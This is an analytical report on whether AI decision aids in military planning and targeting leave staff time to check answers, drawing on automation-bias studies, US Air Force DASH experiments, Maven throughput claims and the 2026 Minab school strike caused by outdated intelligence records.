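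Errors are probably rarer in real use than in these experiments. The AI was wrong half the time in Kim and colleagues' study and on 37 to 50 per cent of the questions in Steyvers and colleagues'. An officer whose interface has been right for three weeks has less reason to be on guard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Because their error rates were so high, the experiments may overstate how vigilant a staff would be in practice.

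Trained staff have advantages that the participants lacked. Kim and colleagues asked people not to search for the answers, and people in Steyvers and colleagues' trivia experiments couldn't look anything up. An intelligence officer can open another feed or telephone the unit that sent the report, and may know that a certain type of battery couldn't have crossed a particular bridge. The security analysts who overruled their AI companion had this kind of expertise. The next section considers how much it still helps when answers arrive faster than people can check them.

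Research on serving officers has so far focused on their attitudes toward AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey can show which features make officers more willing to use a system, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer.

A realistic test of whether serving staff can detect wrong answers would have to be fairly long. If one answer in 20 were wrong, each officer would have to judge 200 answers to meet ten errors, and the experimenters would have to keep the officers from guessing that the test was about errors. Planting more errors would shorten the test, but it would also put the officers on guard, and people already detect errors best when they are on guard.

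## Do faster answers leave time to check them?

Faster software could give staff more time to check doubtful answers, or just give them more answers to check. The best public figures come from US Air Force planning experiments, a small Brazilian pilot study and accounts of how many targets Maven helps its users handle.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force calls its series of experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers worked alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, and built software that proposed actions for one step of that job. DASH therefore tested planning software, not language interfaces as such. Some of the tools may have contained language models, but the Air Force published no results on how crews performed when they asked questions in ordinary words. The experiments are still relevant because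 they compare how long people and machines take to produce proposals that someone then has to check.

In DASH-1 in April 2025, four companies and one Air Force team built software to help crews decide what they could and should do about something they had noticed, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews alone, with errors "on par with human error". Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, and the figures come from an initial analysis. The crews always used the software second, so practice may explain part of the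 gain.

DASH-2 followed that summer, with six companies and one Air Force team. The task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley again described accuracy as on par with human performance.

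Major General Robert Claude was more cautious at a conference in September. He said staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the software's options weren't viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle. For example, he told The War Zone, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

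Both accounts of DASH-2 can be true. Crews also write plans that wouldn't work, so software can match their accuracy and still produce many bad options. If a crew writes ten options and three are bad, software with the same error rate and 30 times the output would produce 300 options, 90 of them bad. The two accounts may also describe different tools. Henley says that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, but gives no such figure for the crews or the other tools.

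Even when crews and software make errors at the same rate, the software's errors may also be harder to find. A crew that wrote its own plan knows whether it looked at the weather forecast, but someone reviewing the software's plan has to find out whether the software took the weather into account.

DASH-3, in September 2025, again involved six companies and one Air Force team, and British crews joined the American and Canadian ones. The crews had to produce complete courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. This time, Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 per cent of the best software's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the crews'. The crews typically took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

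In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explained some of that gap. The organisers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand.

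A headquarters would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

DASH-3 also doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that ignored cloud when choosing a weapon might therefore have lost few marks. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan without invented facts can still overlook the forecast. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that people could use as a starting point.

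The Air Force's announcements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the comparison. They don't say how many participants or plans there were, how the other tools in DASH-3 scored, who graded the plans, or whether the graders knew which plans were the software's. Picking the best of several tools makes the software look better than a typical tool, particularly if each tool produced only a few plans. The announcements also don't say how long people took to check the software's options or how many bad ones they caught.

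Later events have not filled these gaps. A larger experiment in May 2026 combined tools from several companies, and Ohlund reported a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed" before the data analysis was finished (Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). After another DASH event that ended in September, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention (Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Operators could use that attention to check answers, but measuring their workload doesn't show whether they do.

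### What a minute of checking costs

The DASH-2 figures can be used to show how much checking matters. Staff produced three options in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, while software produced ten in eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds. Dividing 320 by 0.8 gives the 400-fold speed advantage that Breaking Defense calculated.

Now suppose that a person has to check each of the software's options, and that each check takes *c* seconds. The advantage becomes

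320 ÷ (0.8 + *c*)

| Time to check each option | Total time per option | Advantage over the staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 seconds | 400-fold |
| 10 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 30-fold |
| 1 minute | 60.8 seconds | 5-fold |
| 5 minutes | 300.8 seconds | Almost none |

When checking takes one minute, people's time accounts for nearly all of the total. Making the software ten times faster would raise the advantage only from 5.26 to 5.33, but halving the checking time would raise it to about ten.

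The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because somebody should check the staff's plans too. If each of those also takes a minute to check, the software's advantage is about sixfold, which is far less than 400-fold but still very useful to a headquarters under attack. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and subtle errors could take much longer to find. To spot the error with the infrared weapon, a checker has to know how its sensor works and look up the forecast for the right place and time.

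The large batches in DASH-2 are harder to check. At a minute each, one person would need 100 hours to check the 6,000 solutions proposed in an hour. But no commander needs 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 for each, and many may be small variations on one another.

Staff could instead have the software rank its options and check only the best few:

| Options checked for each problem | Total checks for 20 problems | Time at 1 minute each | Time at 5 minutes each |
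|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 6,000 | 100 hours | 500 hours |
| Top three | 60 | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Top one | 20 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Checking only the top three makes the task manageable and allows more careful checks. For a single problem, a person could spend five minutes on each of the three and finish in just over 15 minutes, slightly less than the staff took to write three options of their own.

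The ranking may put a better option in 50th place, where nobody will look at it, but this is tolerable if one of the top three is good enough. A more serious problem is that the top three may share a flaw. If each option had a 70 per cent chance of being valid and the errors were independent, all three would be bad less than 3 per cent of the time. But software that ignores cloud could recommend an infrared weapon in all three. Staff who checked carefully would then reject all three and have to start again, while staff in a hurry might be reassured that the options agree.

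Developers can have software check for errors they already know about. Once somebody has noticed the problem with cloud, a simple rule can check all 6,000 options in a fraction of a second and reject those that use infrared weapons in bad weather. This is a strong argument for the supporters, because people no longer have to look for that error and can spend their time on errors that no rule covers. General Claude expected later tools to include factors like weather and blamed their absence partly on the two-week schedule.

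Ranking works for the plans in DASH because a commander needs only one that is good enough. But an officer who asks a chat window which air-defence units have moved needs a complete list, and checking three of the ten units in the reply can't show whether the query missed an eleventh.

### Four Brazilian analysts and a laptop

The pilot study by Dantas and colleagues is closer to a natural-language interface, because it tested the offline assistant that answers questions from Brazilian Air Force manuals. Four image analysts, each with at least four years' experience, took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, using only the manual. The assistant was run on the same test twice with its main model. The first row below shows results for answers giving only the option letter, and the second for answers with two to four lines of justification.

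| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Assistant, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |

The assistant matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5, though the paper's abstract describes it as matching "the human score". It was faster than all four analysts when it gave only answer letters, but slower than Analyst 4 when it justified its answers.

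Dantas and colleagues consider the justifications essential for auditing the answers. When the assistant included them, it finished 6.2 minutes sooner than the average analyst, which leaves 37 seconds to check each answer before losing the time saved. Omitting the justifications raises that to almost two minutes, but the checker then has to find the relevant passage unaided. That check could take nearly as long as answering the question from scratch, which took the analysts an average of 2 minutes 39 seconds. An analyst could save some time by checking the first answers while the assistant worked on the later ones.

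Better hardware would produce justifications faster. The assistant ran on a laptop whose graphics memory was too small for the main model, so the machine kept moving data back and forth, which made every extra word slow to generate. A data-centre computer could write the same lines in seconds. The checker's reading time would then limit the pace, as in the DASH-2 calculation.

Having to justify its answers also seemed to hurt the smallest model, Llama 3.1, which got seven questions right when it gave only a letter and five when it added an explanation. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in its reasoning led it to a wrong option. But a difference of two questions could easily be due to chance, and the two runs used different settings for how much the model's wording varied.

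The pilot compared people's scores with the assistant's. No analyst has yet taken the test or written a report with the assistant's help, so nobody knows whether an analyst using it would still score ten while saving time, or accept its two wrong answers and score eight. The three perfect scores also leave almost no room for the assistant to improve accuracy on questions this easy.

A planned follow-up will use a harder task. The analysts have written a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7. They will repeat the task with the assistant and rate their workload again. Dantas and colleagues also plan to ask them about usability and trust. To find out whether the analysts save time by checking less, the researchers would also need to grade the reports and record how often the analysts open the cited pages.

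### A thousand targets a day, or five thousand

The most widely quoted claim about speed is that Project Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. GZERO Media (2026) attributes this claim to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Maven came out that year.

This is probably another version of the fivefold gain in speed that CSIS traces to the anonymous geospatial-agency official in Manson's book, since 1,000 to 5,000 is also a fivefold increase. If so, the claim comes from one person. No published test supports it, and "process" could mean anything from displaying a possible target to preparing a strike on it.

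Manson describes a limited role for the language models in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with a machine-made transcript. She says they speed up the steps that lead to a quick decision but don't find the targets through computer vision. She told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US Central Command has made a similar claim about AI tools in general, crediting them with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds.

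Recorded numbers are much lower than 5,000 a day. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for the Ukrainians. It sent them 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that this was "not exclusively down to AI". The officials' later total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day.

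The next table shows how much time such numbers would leave for checking. It assumes a cell of 20 people, the size of the one in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, each spending an eight-hour day only on checking. The staffs in the Iran war were presumably much larger, so the times are illustrative.

| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | Staff time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Passed to Ukraine on some days | 2 hours 17 minutes |
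| 267 | Passed to Ukraine on the busiest day | 36 minutes |
| 342 | Average number struck in Iran over 38 days | 28 minutes |
| 1,000 | Struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | Claimed daily capacity with language models | 2 minutes |

Figures from Palantir's Shyam Sankar imply a similarly short time. In a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war with Iran, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours, they spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have checked the targets separately. But if his account is right, the person who prepared the targets had little time to check them.

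Manson argues that staff are losing the ability to cross-check as the process speeds up. Her most vivid evidence is an Army targeting officer who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen, with little information about why the software had chosen them. This is one officer's account, and it concerns computer-vision detections more than typed questions. We also can't tell from it how many detections were wrong, and if most were right, an officer who checked them carefully would have accepted most of them too.

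Kraus wonders whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view of Maven. If they did, they would probably have left out stories like this one, so this story is somewhat more credible. Outsiders can't easily verify any of this because the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Speed matters when a target can move. In one case Manson describes, American staff found what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes after hearing about it. If preparing the strike had taken 16 minutes longer, the launcher might have driven away. Software that cuts those 16 minutes to eight seconds leaves time for a five-minute check and still allows an earlier strike.

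Whether anyone makes that check depends on how commanders use the time they save. Ohlund welcomed the output of DASH-2 because it would let commanders carry out several attacks at once, which uses the saved time for more strikes. A commander could instead set a minimum checking time for each kind of target and accept fewer strikes when the staff can't keep up. For fixed targets such as buildings, planners can do much of the checking before a war begins. The staff then have less to check on the day of a strike, but someone still has to confirm that the building's use hasn't changed since.

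## What the Minab school strike shows about the records behind an answer

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the south-eastern city of Minab. American databases reportedly still listed the building as a military site. A natural-language interface relying on that record would have given the wrong answer even if it had translated an officer's question perfectly and summarised the record faithfully. Better information reportedly existed in a tool that the people choosing targets did not use, because an American analyst had noticed the building's change of use years earlier.

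### What investigators and reporters have established

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack from satellite images, video and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the war. After news of bombs falling on Tehran, staff were telephoning parents to collect their children when the attack began. Several munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many hit the school.

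Public evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images, social media posts and videos that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as attacks on the naval base. It also reported that an internal military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, attributed the same finding to an unnamed US official. The photographs of missile fragments published by Iran's state broadcaster are weaker evidence. The fragments looked like parts of an American Tomahawk, but CNN could not confirm that they came from the school (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

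The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in June that he didn't think "it was us", then conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have led to the strike.

A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command still had it in July, and the Pentagon had not published it by late September. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented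 for a strike of such importance. Another official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency or blame another. The officials agree that the intelligence was out of date but differ on who should have noticed and what part AI played.

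The number of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians, has done the most careful public count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Reuters (2026) and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026) report higher figures from Iranian officials.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Reported by |
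|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the first evening | At least 108, probably an undercount | Associated Press |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, including 123 named children | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175, most of them young children | The Independent |

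The two state media figures may come from the same count, with one version giving 168 as the total number of deaths and the other giving it as the number of children killed. Airwars' list of names fits 168 as the total much better. Iran's government controlled most of the information from Minab and used the deaths in its propaganda, which is a reason to prefer a list of names to an official total.

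### How the record stayed wrong

The fullest account of the database failure comes from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

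An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that this discovery didn't spread widely enough among the intelligence agencies and military staffs. The Decoder's summary instead says that the analyst flagged "changes", although its headline refers to a note identifying a school. A note that reads "new wall and gate on the north side" would be much harder to find and interpret than one that reads "this is now a school".

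The Minab strike was an extreme result of a familiar problem with intelligence records. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

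Old satellite images probably don't explain the error by themselves. The images used for targeting were reportedly seven years old, dating from about 2019. If the building had become a school more than a decade before the strike, the images should already have shown the wall separating it from the base. Either the database's label was older than the images, or somebody looked at the images without realising what the changes meant. A newer image would have helped only if an analyst had used it to reconsider the label.

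Information outside the classified systems could also have exposed the mistake. Reuters found archived copies of the school's official website, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

Several safeguards might then have stopped the strike. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but Wes Bryant, who used to work in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. The office was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts ended that work. American doctrine also includes an optional step called "target vetting", in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command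 did this. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Later reporting by CNN suggests that some commanders were warned directly. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays the accounts of three sources, who said senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts appeared in the software used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the three sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

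If this is right, some people could see how old the information was, and adding a warning to the screen is not enough. The reports don't make clear whether the warning singled out the Minab building or covered a large part of the Iranian target list. The same alert on thousands of entries would do little to help a commander identify the one that contains a school.

### Human error and over-reliance on AI

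Two accounts of the cause have most influenced the debate over AI. The news outlet Semafor published one three weeks after the strike, and Bloomberg published the second in September. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) summarises the second in Russian.

| | Semafor, March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | Analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database | Outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI |
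| Part played by AI | Not the cause, and might have prevented the error | One of several causes |
| Basis | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Findings of an unreleased Pentagon investigation |

Albergotti argues first that the Guard compound was a fixed site that American planners had probably put on a list long before the war, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. The history of the database supports their account, because the analyst's note is certainly older than Maven's language models and the mistaken label seems to be as well.

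Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. This claim is less well supported. A program that searched business listings might well have found the school, but recognising what a building is used for from the air is a different task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old and don't measure the ability to spot a new wall, but they are a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

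Bloomberg's later account has the advantage of coming after the independent investigation reported. But "excessive trust in AI" could describe several failures. Staff might have assumed that any target in Maven had already passed a check. They might have accepted a ranking without opening the record, or relied on software to detect changes it wasn't checking for. Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell which of these the investigators meant, if any.

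Some coverage went further than Bloomberg did. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* blames Palantir's AI for the strike in its headline, but its text says that over-use of Maven contributed, along with faulty intelligence and old images.

The two explanations are compatible. People can create a bad record, fail to correct it for years, and then trust software that uses it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. They were describing the war as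 a whole, but a rush for targets would fit CNN's report about the warnings.

On the available evidence, an additional check would have had the best chance of catching the error in 2019, when the note could have reached the database, or shortly before the strike, when somebody could have acted on the alerts. People arguing over whether to blame "humans" or "AI" can overlook where such a check would have helped.

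### What is known about a language model's part

Very little is known about whether a language model played any part in this strike. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people, including some familiar with the role of AI in the Iran operations, and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The US military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026), but that statement covers the whole campaign and many kinds of software.

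Claude was Maven's language model at the time. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but doesn't say that the school was one of those targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

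Maven's other software could have passed on the mistaken label without any language model. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven identifies potential targets by comparing open sources with classified ones, such as the military databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which also runs MIDB. This describes how Maven works in general and is not evidence about the Minab building. None of these accounts describes an officer typing a question about the site and believing the reply. The strike is good evidence about the records that a natural-language interface would search, but it can't be counted as a failure of such an interface.

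### What an operator would have needed to see

Suppose that, before the war, an officer had asked a chat interface, "What is in this building?" The model wrote a correct query, retrieved the database's label, and answered, "The building is part of a Revolutionary Guard naval facility." Seeing the query wouldn't help the officer catch an error in the label, because the query was correct. Asking a second model that searched the same database wouldn't help either, nor would a confidence figure that covered only whether the model had read the entry correctly.

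The reply is in the present tense, but it rests on a decision an analyst made many years ago. Older interfaces can have the same defect, because a map symbol usually looks the same whether its record is a day or a decade old. A sentence may mislead readers more, because they expect someone who writes "is" to know what is true now.

Age matters more on a long list. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year. The chance that a building has changed within *t* years of the last proper check is

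1 − 0.995^*t*

On a list of 1,000 such buildings, about 5 would be wrong after one year, 34 after seven years and 95 after twenty. A date beside each entry would show this difference, but a general figure for the database's accuracy would not.

A single date can mislead, however. "Last reviewed in 2025" might mean that an analyst studied a new image, or only that someone opened the record and left the label unchanged. An operator needs separate dates for the image, the judgement about what the building is, and the latest review. The next table lists these and other details, with what reports suggest they would have shown for the school.

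| Detail | What it might have shown |
|---|---|
| When the satellite took the latest image used | About 2019 |
| When an analyst last judged what the building was for | Unknown, but possibly before it became a school |
| What the latest reviewer examined | Unknown |
| Reports that disagree with the label | The analyst's note of 2019 |
| Sources that the search did not cover | At least two unconnected databases |
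| Result of the no-strike check, and the age of that list | No match, from a list that staff knew was out of date |
| Open warnings, and who overrode them | Intelligence needs vetting again, overridden by senior commanders |

The "no match" entry is inferred from the fact that the strike went ahead. It is the most dangerous line in the table because an officer could take it as confirmation that the building wasn't a school.

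With those details, the interface could have replied, "The target database lists this building as a naval facility. The latest image behind that entry dates from 2019. A 2019 analyst's note reports changes at the site. This search did not cover public maps." This reply is barely longer than the confident version and gives the officer a reason to look again. The model also has to report the disagreement between the database and the note instead of resolving it. If it is instructed to prefer the authoritative database, it might drop the note as the less reliable source.

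The Minab strike also provides one of the best arguments for natural-language interfaces. The information in the 2019 note was missing from the place where people were trained to look, but an interface that searched every intelligence tool might have found the note in seconds, even if the officer didn't know that the tool that held it existed.

But the search would have worked only if engineers had connected the tool, the officer had permission to see its contents, and the note carried the building's coordinates or database number. Without those identifiers, a search for "school" could miss a note about walls, and a search for "naval facility" could return hundreds of other documents first. Most of this work is linking records, and once that was done, a simple program that matched coordinates could have brought up the note without a language model. The model would be more useful for interpreting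 a vaguely worded note and explaining to the officer why it matters.

Someone would also have had to ask about that building, and few staffs would type a separate question about each of the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A check that depends on a person becoming suspicious is likely to miss sites that look ordinary. Albergotti describes this weakness in the existing procedure, in which reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send one for a detailed computer comparison of old and new images if they notice something odd. At Minab, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to request that comparison.

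### Using AI to check the intelligence

Since the strike, Central Command has moved towards checking targets automatically. Bloomberg reported in September that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises the main ones. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

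These changes address the right problem. A comparison with public maps or business listings could have flagged the school, and software can repeat that check across hundreds of targets without fatigue. But the Pentagon has not published how many mistaken targets the new checks find or how often they raise false alarms.

A rough example shows why both numbers matter. In the list of 1,000 buildings whose records are seven years old, 34 have become civilian. If the software flags 28 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 966, staff have 76 buildings to examine by hand. At half an hour each, this takes 38 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. The six civilian buildings that the software misses remain on the list, and they may be in more danger than before, because an officer can take the absence of a flag as proof that a building is a valid target.

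People still have to do the 38 hours of review. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. Reviewing the flagged buildings would take ten people half a day and one person most of a week. This comparison is only illustrative, because other analysts may do the work. Still, AI checks save the most lives when someone has time to investigate what they flag.

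Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and an officer removes the building from the strike list, the database entry will still read "naval facility" until someone changes it, and a different system could return that label the next day. As happened after 2019, the correct information would be in one tool but missing from the record that others rely on. A useful reform would make someone responsible for correcting the entry behind each flag by a deadline, and show the flag to anyone who queries the building in the meantime.

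The investigation's own findings could also fail to reach the people who need them. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes might have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, which takes more than accurate copying from a database. If planners doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own targeting doctrine also makes commanders responsible for distinguishing military objects from civilian ones.

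The presumption about doubt makes provenance legally as well as practically important. An interface that leaves out details about its sources can remove the doubt that should make a commander pause. An officer who reads only that a building "is" a naval facility has no reason to doubt it, but would have one if the interface also showed that the latest image was seven years old and that an analyst had reported changes since the original assessment.

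Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The known facts give this view considerable support. The compound couldn't move, planners had probably chosen it well in advance, and anyone could have found the school online. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

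A defence of the commanders would rest on what they knew and had time to do. Because feasibility depends on the circumstances, a mistake doesn't by itself prove a violation. They might argue that they reasonably relied on a list that analysts and military lawyers had reviewed, or that rechecking every old entry would have meant losing surprise on the opening day. That defence becomes much weaker if they bypassed warnings about this target, and somewhat weaker if the warnings were general. The unpublished report may settle which it was. Lawyers were still analysing the public evidence in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike broke international humanitarian law.

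Better tools may also raise the standard that commanders have to meet. Comparing a thousand targets with public maps by hand could take a staff weeks, and a commander might reasonably say there was no time for it. If software can do it in minutes, the comparison becomes feasible before almost any planned strike, and a commander who doesn't run it, or ignores the result, will have a harder time explaining why.
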